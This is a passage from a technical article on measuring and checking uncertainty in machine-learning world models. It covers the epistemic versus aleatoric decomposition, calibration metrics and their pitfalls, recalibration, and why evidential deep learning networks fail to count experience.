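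Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a different belief, that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Someone who believes this already knows a lot about the coin, and one toss would tell them the rest. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. It also changes when the range of possible probabilities shifts but its width stays the same. It is 0.04 bits if the probability lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.08 bits if it lies anywhere between 0.45 and 0.85.

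Mutual information's share of the entropy also depends on the number of classes. With *W* = 2 and no data, it is about 3 of the 5 bits, or 60 per cent, for 32 classes and 28 per cent for two classes, while doubt is 1 in both cases.

Wimmer and colleagues object that the aleatoric part depends on the learner's current belief. The untossed coin's 0.72 bits are an average over every bias the coin might have. If the coin has two heads, the true figure is 0. They trained image classifiers on between 1 and 100 per cent of two datasets, using ensembles of ten networks and a method that samples around a single trained network. The randomness in the images did not depend on the size of the training set, yet in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data grew. The aleatoric variance that Kendall and Gal measured hardly changed with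 more data, but these results show that aleatoric estimates do not always stay flat.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic uncertainty and randomness. Before any data arrive, good measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives zero, even when the outcome really is random. The difference is then at best a lower bound on the true randomness.

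How serious these objections are depends on what the measure is used for. The maximum for the coin with two heads or two tails is correct for finding the most informative next toss, but misleading as a sign of how little experience a prediction is based on. A count such as *S* shows that more directly. Researchers have not settled on one measure. Of the 16 methods that Jürgens and colleagues list for learning a distribution over predictions, six measure epistemic uncertainty with a total like *S*, five with a variance, four with mutual information and one with the entropy of the learned distribution.

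### Too many meanings for two words

Bickford Smith and colleagues (*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2024) object more generally to dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Researchers want to know how uncertain a model is, how much that uncertainty would change with more data, how well the model predicts and how variable the data are. Because they have only two terms for all of this, they end up giving different quantities the same name. "Aleatoric", for example, can refer to the variability of the training data, the variability of the test data, or the entropy of a model's predictions after unlimited training. These three can differ, particularly if the model is misspecified.

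They treat mutual information as an estimate of how far the predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. The estimate depends on the model's own belief, so it can be badly wrong when data are scarce. After the cheetah's eight lucky landings, the mutual information is 0.06 bits, so the entropy is expected to fall from 0.47 to about 0.41. But the true landing rate is 60 per cent, so the entropy will actually rise to 0.97. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors in such estimates even in very simple models that were certain to reach the truth eventually, though the errors shrank as the data grew.

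In their comparisons, using mutual information to choose which data to collect still led to better predictions than choosing the data with the highest entropy, although entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run fall in the same settings. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next observation, which is what someone choosing that observation needs to know.

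They prefer to start from a decision and the loss that follows from it. Uncertainty is then the model's expected loss for its best action, and the reducible part is the amount by which further data would lower that expected loss. This part depends on how the agent collects data, so an agent that never jumps can have a lot of uncertainty about jumping that its own experience will never reduce. Checking whether the expected loss matches the actual loss is a separate step that requires outside data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) agrees that the two words have too many meanings, but includes the comparison with outside data in its measure of risk, as a bias term.

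### When entropy is the right measure

The decision-based view also provides the best argument for entropy. Suppose a model must report a probability for each outcome, and the penalty is the surprise, −log₂ p, at the outcome that occurs. The expected penalty under the model's predictive distribution is lowest when the reported probabilities match that distribution, and this minimum is the predictive entropy. Entropy is therefore the right measure of total risk under this penalty, wherever the uncertainty comes from. Other penalties lead to other measures, such as the variance when the penalty is the squared error in the predicted height of the cheetah's torso.

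Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a similar argument from Bayesian statisticians, that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to decide now. If the cheetah must make a single jump, a 50 per cent chance of falling is equally bad whether the estimate is based on ten thousand earlier jumps or none. An agent that avoided only actions with high doubt could choose this jump simply because it is familiar, and it would still fall half the time.

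The source of the uncertainty does matter when the agent can postpone the decision or act to learn more, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out. A few practice jumps would be worthwhile if the 50 per cent reflected ignorance, but pointless if it was already well established.

The amount of evidence also matters over several jumps, even if the agent learns nothing in between. If the chance of falling is known to be 50 per cent, two independent jumps both end in falls 25 per cent of the time. If every chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible, the probability of two falls is 33 per cent, because a first fall makes a second more likely. The expected number of falls is 1 in both cases. A rollout that draws each jump separately from the average prediction would give 25 per cent in both, and so would underestimate the risk of two falls in a row when the chance of falling is unknown.

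All of this concerns the model's expected loss, which can be far from its actual loss. For the door that has opened on all 198 attempts, the expected loss is 0.05 bits. If somebody has locked it since, the actual loss on the next attempt is 7.6 bits.

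## How can uncertainty be checked against what later happens?

For the locked door, the model's expected loss was 0.05 bits and its actual loss was 7.6. Nothing computed from the model alone could reveal that gap. Checking an uncertainty estimate takes real outcomes that the model has not trained on, and a procedure like this one:

1. Set aside whole episodes of real experience before training starts. Holding out random steps is not enough, because the almost identical steps before and after them would stay in the training data.
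2. Save checkpoints as the agent gathers experience, and freeze them.
3. Choose starting points in the reserved episodes, far enough apart that the rollouts do not overlap. Give every checkpoint the same images up to each starting point and the same recorded actions after it.
4. Store the uncertainty estimate and the error at every depth, along with the checkpoint and the starting point. If the model samples its predictions, run several rollouts, and decide beforehand whether to score single samples or their average.
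5. Choose the metrics and the depths before looking at the results.
6. Test separately whether the estimate falls with data, whether it ranks predictions by their error, and whether its size matches the error.

The actions in step 3 are easy to misalign. Singh found that the published evaluation code for the four-legged robot model supplied each action one step late, which raised the one-step error by 55 per cent. Such a misalignment could by itself make an uncertainty estimate look overconfident.

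We test whether the estimate falls by comparing its average across checkpoints at the same depth and starting points. It helps to do this separately for movements the agent has practised and movements it has not. Suppose the cheetah gallops constantly between two checkpoints but never kicks on its back. If the estimate falls equally for both movements, it may depend more on training time than on relevant experience. The model could also have learned something from galloping that helps it predict kicks, in which case its error on kicks should have fallen too.

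### Measuring the ranking

An invented example shows how the metrics work. One checkpoint makes five predictions of the torso's position ten steps ahead. Each prediction is a Gaussian distribution with its own standard deviation, and all numbers are in centimetres.

| Prediction | Stated standard deviation | Real minus predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | +4 |
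| 4 | 4 | −3 |
| 5 | 5 | +10 |

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the stated uncertainties and the absolute errors with their ranks. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a prediction's two ranks and *n* is the number of predictions. Here the errors rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, so four of the differences are 1 or −1 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Multiplying every stated uncertainty by ten would not change it. As *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) points out, this makes it a measure of how informative the uncertainty is, independent of its magnitude.

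Rank correlation gives the same weight to swapping the two smallest errors as to swapping the two largest, although the largest usually matter more. We can instead drop the most uncertain fifth of the predictions and see how much of the average error goes with it:

error removed = 1 − (average error of the remaining predictions) / (average error of all predictions)

In the example, this means dropping prediction 5, which lowers the average error from 4 to 2.5 centimetres, a reduction of 37.5 per cent. Dropping a prediction at random would leave the error unchanged on average, and dropping any other single prediction would not lower it more. The random and best possible reductions both belong next to the result, because if all the errors were about equal, even a perfect ranking would reduce the average error very little.

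Both metrics work for doubt even though it has no unit. But Wen and colleagues set a minimum doubt of 0.01. If many predictions reach that minimum late in training, they all have the same doubt and can't be ranked by it.

### Measuring the size

Coverage is the share of errors that fall within a stated interval:

coverage at *k* = (number of predictions with |error| ≤ k × stated standard deviation) / n

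For a calibrated Gaussian, coverage should be about 68 per cent at *k* = 1 and 95 per cent at *k* = 2. In the example, only predictions 2 and 4 are within one standard deviation, so coverage at *k* = 1 is 40 per cent. All five are within two standard deviations, so coverage at *k* = 2 is 100 per cent.

A reliability diagram checks many intervals at once. For each prediction, we find the probability that the model gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred. For the five predictions, these probabilities are 0.02, 0.69, 0.91, 0.23 and 0.98. The diagram plots the share of these probabilities at or below each threshold *p*. A calibrated model gives a diagonal line because, for example, a quarter of the outcomes should land in the lowest quarter of their predicted distributions. The shares here are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Two of the five outcomes landed in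 the lowest quarter and two in the highest, as happens when the predicted distributions are too narrow.

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) computes a calibration loss from the diagram by adding up the squared gaps from the diagonal. For the three thresholds above, the loss is 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.15² = 0.055.

For an ensemble, the usual check is the ratio of its spread to the error of its average prediction. If the standard deviations in the table were the spreads of five models, their root mean square would be 3.3 centimetres, against a root mean square error of 5.1, giving a ratio of 0.65. The ideal ratio is slightly below 1. If the real outcome and *M* predictions were all independent draws from one distribution with variance *s*², the error of the average prediction would have variance *s*²(1 + 1/*M*), so the ideal ratio for five models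 would be 0.91. If the outcome also varies by chance in a way the spread leaves out, that variance has to be added to the squared spread before the ratio is calculated.

Papers define this ratio differently. Singh divides the mean absolute error by the mean spread, which gives 0.80 for a calibrated Gaussian. The example scores 1.33 by this definition, and even a score of 1 would mean overconfidence.

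The expected normalized calibration error, or ENCE, makes the comparison separately for different levels of uncertainty. We sort the predictions by stated uncertainty and divide them into bins. In each bin we compare the root mean square error (RMSE) with the root of the mean stated variance (RMV):

ENCE = average over the bins of |RMSE − RMV| / RMV

If predictions 1 and 2 form one bin and the other three form another, the gap is 0 in the first bin and 0.58 in the second, so the ENCE is 0.29.

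### What critics say about these scores

In the first bin, the stated uncertainties are 1 and 2 and the errors are 2 and 1. The bin gets a perfect score even though the order is reversed. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) explains that averaging within a bin loses track of which error belongs to which uncertainty. It also recommends binning by features of the input. For the cheetah, we could put hard landings and steady running in separate bins. If they share a bin, uncertainties that are too small for every landing and too large for all steady running can average out and look correct.

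Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression*, point out that widening prediction intervals can raise coverage, and that correct coverage overall does not guarantee correct coverage at any particular point. A model that gives every prediction the same standard deviation can have a perfect reliability diagram. According to *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), averages over a test set cannot directly show whether the uncertainty is right for individual inputs, and binning only partly solves this.

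*Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) shows that even for a well-calibrated dataset, the ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins, because with more bins, each holds fewer predictions and its average is noisier. For 1,500 Gaussian errors with perfectly calibrated uncertainties, the score is about 0.06 with 15 bins and 0.11 with 60.

*Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression and its impact on calibration* (2023) adds that the ENCE has no passing threshold, so it can be used to compare two models but not to establish that either is well calibrated. The paper suggests computing the ENCE for several numbers of bins, extrapolating to zero bins, and checking whether the result is compatible with zero.

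Even the formula varies between papers. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* squares the RMSE and the RMV before comparing them, so a bin with an RMV of 2 and an RMSE of 4 contributes 3 instead of 1. Scores from papers that use different versions are therefore not comparable.

Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting results for the same predictions, which would let researchers pick the metric that makes their method look best. They recommend the ENCE and a score that combines coverage with interval width. They also cite an earlier comparison of four metrics on four synthetic datasets, in which the researchers preferred a score based on the reliability diagram. Since the two comparisons led to different recommendations, it is safer to choose several metrics in advance and publish the reliability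 diagrams with them.

### A shared trend can pass for a good ranking

The most serious mistake is to pool predictions from different checkpoints. Suppose there are two predictions at an early checkpoint and two at a late one:

| Checkpoint | Uncertainty | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.21 | 8 |
| Early | 0.19 | 12 |
| Late | 0.11 | 1 |
| Late | 0.09 | 3 |

Across all four predictions, the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and error is about 0.84. Within each checkpoint it is −1, because the prediction with the lower uncertainty has the larger error. The pooled correlation is high only because training lowered both uncertainty and error.

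Switching to ranks does not solve the problem, as the pooled rank correlation is still 0.6. An agent only ever has one checkpoint to use, and dropping the more uncertain prediction would raise its average error from 10 to 12 at the early checkpoint and from 2 to 3 at the late one. Pooling the checkpoints hides this, because dropping the more uncertain half of the pooled predictions cuts the average error from 6 to 2.

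Depth produces the same artefact. Errors usually grow over a rollout, so any number that also grows will correlate with them, including a count of the steps. Singh's rank correlation of +0.90 pools all the steps up to the hundredth, so depth could explain some of it. Two results suggest it doesn't explain all of it. The disagreement ranked the errors better than the step count did, and its rank correlation across 20 trajectories was still +0.83 at a depth of one step, where the count is constant.

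The rank correlation across trajectories should be calculated separately for each checkpoint and depth, then averaged. Coverage should also be calculated separately. Suppose intervals meant to cover 68 per cent of outcomes are too wide at shallow depths, where they cover 90 per cent, and too narrow at deep ones, where they cover 46 per cent. Their average coverage would still be exactly 68 per cent.

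### Too few trajectories, and other traps

Comparing predictions at a single depth leaves far fewer independent data points than the size of the dataset suggests. The robot data that Singh used contain 10,000 time steps but only 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. With 20 independent predictions of one quantity, a perfectly calibrated model would often score between about 48 and 88 per cent on a coverage test with a target of 68 per cent. Adjacent steps of one rollout share most of their error, so treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Singh therefore resampled whole trajectories when calculating the margins of error.

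An earlier version of that analysis gave a misleading result because the sample was too small. With four held-out trajectories, the ratio of one-step error to spread appeared to be 1.8 times as high on training data as on new data. With 20 trajectories, it was 0.92 times as high, which was compatible with no difference. At a hundred steps, the ratio was 0.65 times as high on training data as on new data, so testing on training data did make the model look better calibrated.

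Another mistake is to measure uncertainty and error in different spaces. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a method for video models that predict the results of a robot's actions. For each small piece of the latent video, C3 gives the probability that the latent error is below a chosen threshold. If these probabilities are calibrated, about 80 per cent of the pieces given 80 per cent confidence should have errors below the threshold. C3 then converts the confidences into a colour map over the visible video. But calibration for latent errors does not guarantee calibration for pixels, since one latent error may change a whole leg while another changes almost nothing visible.

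Latent errors are also hard to compare between checkpoints, because training changes the encoder. If every latent value shrank by half, every latent error would too, even if the predictions were no better. A physical quantity such as the torso's position keeps the same unit throughout training.

The agent's behaviour also changes during training. If we tested each checkpoint on the agent's latest episodes, the early model would be tested on a cheetah flailing on the spot and the late model on a cheetah at full speed. The error might rise even though the model had improved at predicting both. We can track changes in the model by testing every checkpoint on the same episodes, drawn from many stages of training. Fresh episodes from the current agent then show how well the model's uncertainty works where the agent now needs it. Singh names a 2022 comparison by Lu and colleagues as the closest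 precedent. It tested several uncertainty measures under the kind of shift that occurs when an agent learns inside its model, and reported how well each measure ranked the true errors separately from its linear correlation with them.

### Recalibrating on held-out data

If the size of the uncertainty is wrong, held-out data can also help correct it. Malik and colleagues do this each time their agent has gathered new experience:

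1. Split the recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the world model on the training set.
3. For each transition in the calibration set, find the probability that the model gave to an outcome at or below the real one, as for a reliability diagram.
4. Fit an increasing function *R* that converts each stated probability into the share of outcomes observed at or below that level.
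5. Pass all later predictions through *R*.

In the five-prediction example, *R* would turn 0.25 into about 0.4 and 0.75 into about 0.6. The model's 50 per cent interval, from the original 0.25 level to the 0.75 level, held only 20 per cent of the outcomes, so the corrected 50 per cent interval has to be wider. Malik and colleagues fit a separate function for each number in the robot's state. They stress that the final check needs a third set of data, used for neither training nor recalibration.

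A simpler correction multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor. For the five predictions, a factor of 1.54 makes the overall stated uncertainty equal to the overall error. The table uses the same five predictions both to fit the factor and to score it, which is acceptable only as an illustration.

| Metric | Before | After | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
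| Error removed by dropping the most uncertain fifth | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Coverage within one standard deviation | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| Calibration loss | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0 |
| ENCE | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0 |

The two ranking metrics do not change. The function *R* has the same limitation when the predictions are Gaussian. It changes how many standard deviations an interval must span, but that number is the same for every prediction, so the order of the intervals by width stays the same. For the late checkpoint in the first table of invented cheetah predictions, recalibration would widen all the intervals, but the stumble, which had the largest error, would still have the narrowest one.

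Scaling uncertainty by a different factor at each depth can change how predictions at different depths rank by uncertainty, but not how two predictions at the same depth rank. Singh's robot model needed such factors because its disagreement was too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 42 at 368 steps. Malik and colleagues add that if the predictions do not all come from the same family of distributions, recalibration can produce intervals that are correct on average but too wide to be useful.

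Tracking the correction over training directly tests whether uncertainty and error fall in step. If they do, the factor fitted at an early checkpoint should still work at a later one. The straight line fitted to a curve would fail this test, because the factor needed at *x* = 1 grew from 8 to 833.

The same test works for uncertainty once we have a rule for converting it into an expected error. In the shared-trend example, the early checkpoint had an average uncertainty of 0.20 and an average error of 10, so the simplest rule is to multiply by 50. At the late checkpoint, the average uncertainty was 0.10, so the rule predicts an average error of 5. The actual average was 2, which means the error fell much faster than the uncertainty.

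### Finding a target for epistemic uncertainty

All these tests compare uncertainty with total error, which includes error due to chance. Nobody can directly observe epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from inexperience. If random gusts of wind cause most of the error, even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty might hardly correlate with total error.

In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) propose excess risk as the target for uncertainty estimates. Excess risk is the model's expected loss on a given input, minus the loss that even the best possible predictor would have because of chance. With squared error, it is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome.

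Repeated outcomes can be used to estimate excess risk, the part of the average squared error that a better model could avoid. Suppose the cheetah performs the same jump three times and lands 9, 12 and 15 centimetres past a mark, while the model predicted 17. The average squared error is (64 + 25 + 4)/3, or 31. The variance of the landings, dividing by one less than the number of landings, is (9 + 0 + 9)/2, or 9. The estimated excess risk is 31 − 9 = 22, which corresponds to a typical avoidable error of √22, or about 4.7 centimetres.

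The repeats have to vary everything the model cannot observe. If the experimenter restores a saved simulator state that includes the current gust of wind, all three jumps have the same wind. The variance will then be too small, and the experimenter will attribute some of the error due to chance to the model's ignorance.

DEUP trains a second model to predict the first model's error on new inputs, then subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance. If no such estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues use the whole predicted error as a cautious upper estimate. Unlike a common multiplier, the second model can correct the ranking of uncertainties, because it can learn that stumbles produce large errors even when the first model is confident.

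The second model must learn from errors on data that the first had not trained on, since errors on training data are usually too small. An agent that keeps exploring can use each new observation as a test before adding it to the training set. But once the first model trains on that observation, its error there will fall, so the recorded error soon goes out of date. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model more than the input, which was not enough on its own in their experiments. They add information about the first model's training data, such as how densely the data cover the area around the input.

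Excess risk includes error from using the wrong type of model. At *x* = 1, the straight line's excess risk stays at about 0.028 however many observations it is fitted to, while its posterior variance falls towards zero. Excess risk is therefore a good target for estimating how wrong the model is, but a poor one for measuring how much experience it has had, because more data of the same kind does not reduce this part of the error.

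Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, offer a different standard for models that predict a distribution over possible probabilities, such as a Dirichlet. They group all the inputs for which the model predicts the same distribution, and require that distribution to match the real spread of probabilities within the group. If it does, the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over the group.

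One outcome per input cannot show whether the predicted probability for each input is right. Suppose a model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a cheetah will fall on each of many different jumps. Every jump may really be a toss-up, or half of them may always end in a fall and the other half never. Either way, about half of the recorded jumps will end in falls. If the cheetah performs each jump twice, the two results will agree about half of the time with toss-ups and always with fixed outcomes.

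Two outcomes per input also give the size of the spread:

variance of the true probabilities = (share of pairs with two falls) − (overall share of falls)²

If half of the jumps have a 90 per cent chance of a fall and half have a 10 per cent chance, 41 per cent of the pairs will be two falls. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.41 leaves a variance of 0.16, which we can compare with the model's estimate. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies this two-outcome version and uses the pairs both to check the model's estimate of epistemic variance and to recalibrate it.

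More outcomes per input reveal more of the distribution's shape, and Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k* for *k* outcomes. A simulator can easily produce many outcomes from the same input. A physical robot cannot return to exactly the same state, so repeated outcomes are harder to get, and some outcomes, such as a patient's recovery, happen only once.

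### Testing against known odds

Some physical processes have known probabilities, so researchers don't need to estimate them from repeated real outcomes. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) used such processes to test six video models on nine scenes, including dice, playing cards, roulette and a ball falling through rows of pegs. Each model generated 32 videos of each scene from the same starting image and text description, with only the random seed changed. A vision-language model read the outcome from each video, and its readings matched human ones in 93.8 per cent of a sample of 162.

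They measured the total variation distance between the generated outcomes and the known odds, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a fair die, it is 0 if every face comes up equally often and 0.83 if only one face appears. Google's Veo 3.1 produced the same face every time, so it scored 0.83. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super had the best score on the dice, 0.28. Even a perfect model would average about 0.16 over 32 throws because of sampling noise, but Cosmos3-Super's deviation from the known odds was still statistically significant.

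In 28 of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos to test, the outcome frequencies differed significantly from the known odds. Usually, the model produced a few outcomes far too often. No model was best across the scenes, but some did well on simple ones. For example, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 sent a ball left and right equally often at a symmetrical fork. Sadeghi and colleagues caution that a test with 32 videos can reliably detect only large errors, so a nonsignificant result does not show that a model is calibrated.

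The distance also covers only videos with a readable outcome. None of the models produced more than three usable videos of a swinging double pendulum, mostly because the rods bent or broke. Sadeghi and colleagues reduced one model's excessive repetition by weakening the setting that makes videos follow their instructions closely, but fewer videos then had a readable outcome.

Comparing a model's predictions with known odds tests the predicted probabilities, but not how much experience they are based on. A model trained on no dice rolls would still pass the dice test if it gave each face the same probability.

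## Can a neural network learn to count its own experience?

A neural network has no table of visit counts, and training adjusts its weights to improve predictions rather than to count visits. To measure how much evidence it has, the network needs an output for that amount, and training has to make that output grow with experience.

Evidential deep learning, named after a 2018 paper by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, is an attempt to make a network count its own experience. The last layer of an ordinary classifier produces one raw number per class, and the classifier turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. An evidential network instead makes each raw number non-negative and treats it as the evidence for that class. Adding the prior's share gives the concentrations of a Dirichlet distribution, and the prediction and its uncertainty are calculated from these as they are in a table. This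 takes one network and one pass, whereas an ensemble has to train and run several networks.

An output labelled "evidence" is not necessarily a count of experience. LucidWM, the world model built by Wen and colleagues, converts raw outputs to evidence with the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which turns 0 into 0.69. If the 32 raw outputs for one part of the latent state all start near 0, their evidence adds up to about 22, and with *W* = 2 the doubt is about 0.08 before the network has trained on any transitions.

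### Why more evidence always lowers the loss

Training minimizes a loss, so whether the evidence tracks the data depends on what the loss rewards. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, analyse a common one, which for a single training example comes to

(squared distance between prediction and outcome) + (1 − sum of the squared predicted probabilities) / (W + S + 1)

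The outcome counts as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. The second term is the model's own expected squared error, the same quantity as in the table of counts.

Suppose the network gives the cheetah a 70 per cent chance of landing a jump. The first term depends only on this prediction, so changing the evidence does not affect it. With *W* = 2, the second term falls from 0.038 at an evidence of 8 to 0.0004 at an evidence of 998. Raising the evidence therefore lowers the loss on every example, whether it is the first jump or the thousandth, and the loss is lowest when the evidence is infinite. The Dirichlet distribution then shrinks to a single point and the doubt is 0.

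Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved in 2022 that a similar loss leads to this collapse. Jürgens and colleagues extended the proof to networks that predict measurements or counts instead of classes, and tested for the collapse in a small experiment. They generated yes-or-no outcomes whose true probability varied between 50 and 90 per cent, and trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 of them. To see how uncertain the predictions should be, they retrained an ordinary network on 100 freshly drawn datasets. The predictions of those networks varied considerably, but the evidential network gave intervals of almost zero width.

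In a second test, they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples. The concentrations were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, so the networks' uncertainty estimates kept falling even though they had no new experience. A world model's uncertainty could likewise fall from one checkpoint to the next just because it was trained for longer.

A loss that compares only the average prediction with the outcome has no such preference, but it leaves the total undetermined, as the proof about Dirichlets with equal means showed. In the same test, networks trained with that kind of loss reached widely different concentrations, although they differed only in their random starting weights.

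### A target that ignores the amount of data

Designers prevent the collapse by adding a penalty for evidence. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's Dirichlet and the prior, a measure of how far one distribution is from the other, multiplied by a weight λ. Fitting the data then raises the evidence, while the penalty lowers it. If the first effect grew with the number of observations while the second stayed constant, the total evidence would track that number.

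Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, calculated where the balance settles. For a loss made up of the expected surprise plus λ times the penalty, the best concentrations are

prior + (1/λ) × true class probabilities

The total evidence is therefore 1/λ. If the cheetah lands 70 per cent of its jumps and λ is 0.01, the ideal network outputs 70 units of evidence for landing and 30 for falling. Once it has enough jumps to learn the odds, these numbers are the same after two thousand jumps as after two million. At λ = 0.0001, the default in Shen and colleagues' experiments, the total is 10,000.

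The number of examples cancels out because training applies the penalty to every example, so doubling the data doubles both the penalty and the term it opposes. In Bayes' rule, the prior enters only once and each observation adds to it. If the penalty applied only once to each input, the same formula would give an evidence of *N*/λ after *N* visits, which equals the count when λ is 1. But camera images almost never repeat, so it is not obvious which examples to count as visits to the same input.

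Making λ smaller as the dataset grows would not solve this. The evidence would rise by the same amount for a gallop that the cheetah has practised many times as for a kick that appears in the data only a few times, so the model's uncertainty would fall as the dataset grew, regardless of how much of the data was relevant to each movement.

The theorem covers a wide class of evidential losses. With a penalty added, the squared-error loss above also has a fixed target, but there is no simple formula for it. The result assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and training that finds the best solution, so real networks could behave differently. Shen and colleagues tested this by training on samples of different sizes, using artificial points from two-dimensional Gaussian distributions and small real images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. As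 the training sets grew, accuracy on held-out data rose while the average mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, stayed almost constant.

The training setting λ also affects the estimate of chance. By the paper's formula, a network that has seen unlimited tosses of a fair coin attributes 0.94 bits to chance if λ is 0.1 and 0.99 bits if λ is 0.01. The true figure is 1 bit, and the estimate should not depend on λ.

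Shen and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 proofs, which had treated the entropy of a single-point distribution as 0 when it is minus infinity. After the correction, one of the three theorems, about what happens when the penalty is too weak, no longer holds, but the result about collapse without a penalty still holds.

Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an uncertainty budget for the whole training set. In their yes-or-no experiment, adding a penalty widened the intervals, but the intervals still differed substantially from the true spread, especially for inputs outside the range of the data. Varying the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.5 made little difference.

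### Useful warnings without a count

An evidential network can still be good at spotting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues trained one type, Belief Matching, on CIFAR-10 and measured how often its mutual information was higher for an image from another dataset than for a familiar one, with 0.5 as chance. The scores were between 0.87 and 0.99 on four sets of unfamiliar or distorted images. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, they fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. Smaller values of λ, which mean more evidence for every training image, generally gave better detection. Tuning the network for this task will therefore increase the evidence without any new data.

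Some networks have the number of examples built in. PostNet, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, multiplies the number of training examples in each class by an estimate of how densely those examples surround the input. In the same CIFAR-10 test it scored between 0.86 and 0.97, no better than Belief Matching. NatPN, a later version with a single density estimate for all classes, scored between 0.15 and 0.26, far worse than chance. Density is hard to estimate when the inputs have many dimensions. The network that compresses the images can also place unfamiliar images in the same region as familiar ones, which gives them a high estimated density.

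For their own remedy, Shen and colleagues return to training many networks. They train 100, each on a random 80 per cent of the data, and then train one more to output a Dirichlet that matches the spread of the 100 predictions. Because the target now depends on the data, it can narrow as the data grow. In their test, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily, and detection scores on CIFAR-10 were between 0.90 and 0.98. The size of the uncertainty may still be wrong, since any two subsets share most of their examples. A simple average, for example, would vary only half as much across these subsets as across fresh datasets. The final network needs only one pass per prediction, but the designer has to train 101 networks.

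### Networks that cannot learn from what is new to them

The opposite failure is evidence that stays near zero after the network has trained on an example. Pandey and colleagues prove that if an evidential network outputs zero evidence for an example, the gradient of its loss on that example is also zero. Zero evidence is the correct output for a completely unfamiliar example, but because training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the network then learns nothing from that example.

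The cause is the function that turns raw outputs into evidence. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, is flat for every negative raw output. Softplus is never flat, but its slope is only 0.007 at a raw output of −5, compared with 0.5 at 0. Pandey and colleagues trained a ReLU network on four handwritten digits, and its accuracy stopped at 50 per cent because two of the digits produced zero evidence. On CIFAR-100, a similar network reached about 36 per cent, far below an ordinary classifier.

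They fix this by adding a term that applies when the raw output for the correct class is negative. The term pushes that output up with a force equal to the network's doubt, so the push is strongest at zero evidence and fades as evidence accumulates. This restarts learning. But the push depends on the network's current doubt, not on how many similar examples came before, so it does not by itself produce a count.

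LucidWM also uses softplus, so its doubt could fall slowly on the first visits to something new. Its small prior should help, because the same amount of evidence changes the prediction more. For example, suppose all 32 raw outputs are −5, which gives LucidWM a doubt of 0.90, and the loss is the negative log probability of the outcome. The gradient on the correct class's raw output then has a size of about 0.09 in LucidWM, compared with 0.006 under the more common prior of one observation per class and 0.97 in an ordinary classifier.

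### How LucidWM ties evidence to experience

Wen and colleagues accept that a loss on the prediction alone cannot determine the evidence. Their answer combines three parts:

1. The transition network's existing outputs serve as evidence, so the model needs no additional parameters.
2. A penalty, the KL divergence from a Dirichlet with no evidence, pulls every prediction towards a doubt of 1.
3. The fit pulls the prediction towards a target, which is the model's estimate of the next latent state after it has seen the next image.

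The fit can keep the evidence high because a prediction limits how large the doubt can be. If the network gives one of three classes a probability of 0.99 and the other two 0.005 each, its doubt cannot exceed 0.015, which requires at least 131 units of evidence when *W* = 2. Where the agent has seen a kick end the same way many times, removing that evidence would make the prediction worse. For an action it has never tried in that state, there is no outcome to fit, so nothing stops the penalty from removing the evidence.

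Wen and colleagues' Proposition 4 makes this precise. For one combination of state and action with *N* recorded transitions, the loss is

N × (KL divergence of the prediction from the target) + β × (penalty)

where β is a positive weight and the target gives every class some probability. They prove that at the minimum:

- the doubt equals *K* times the smallest predicted probability, which is the highest doubt that the prediction allows;
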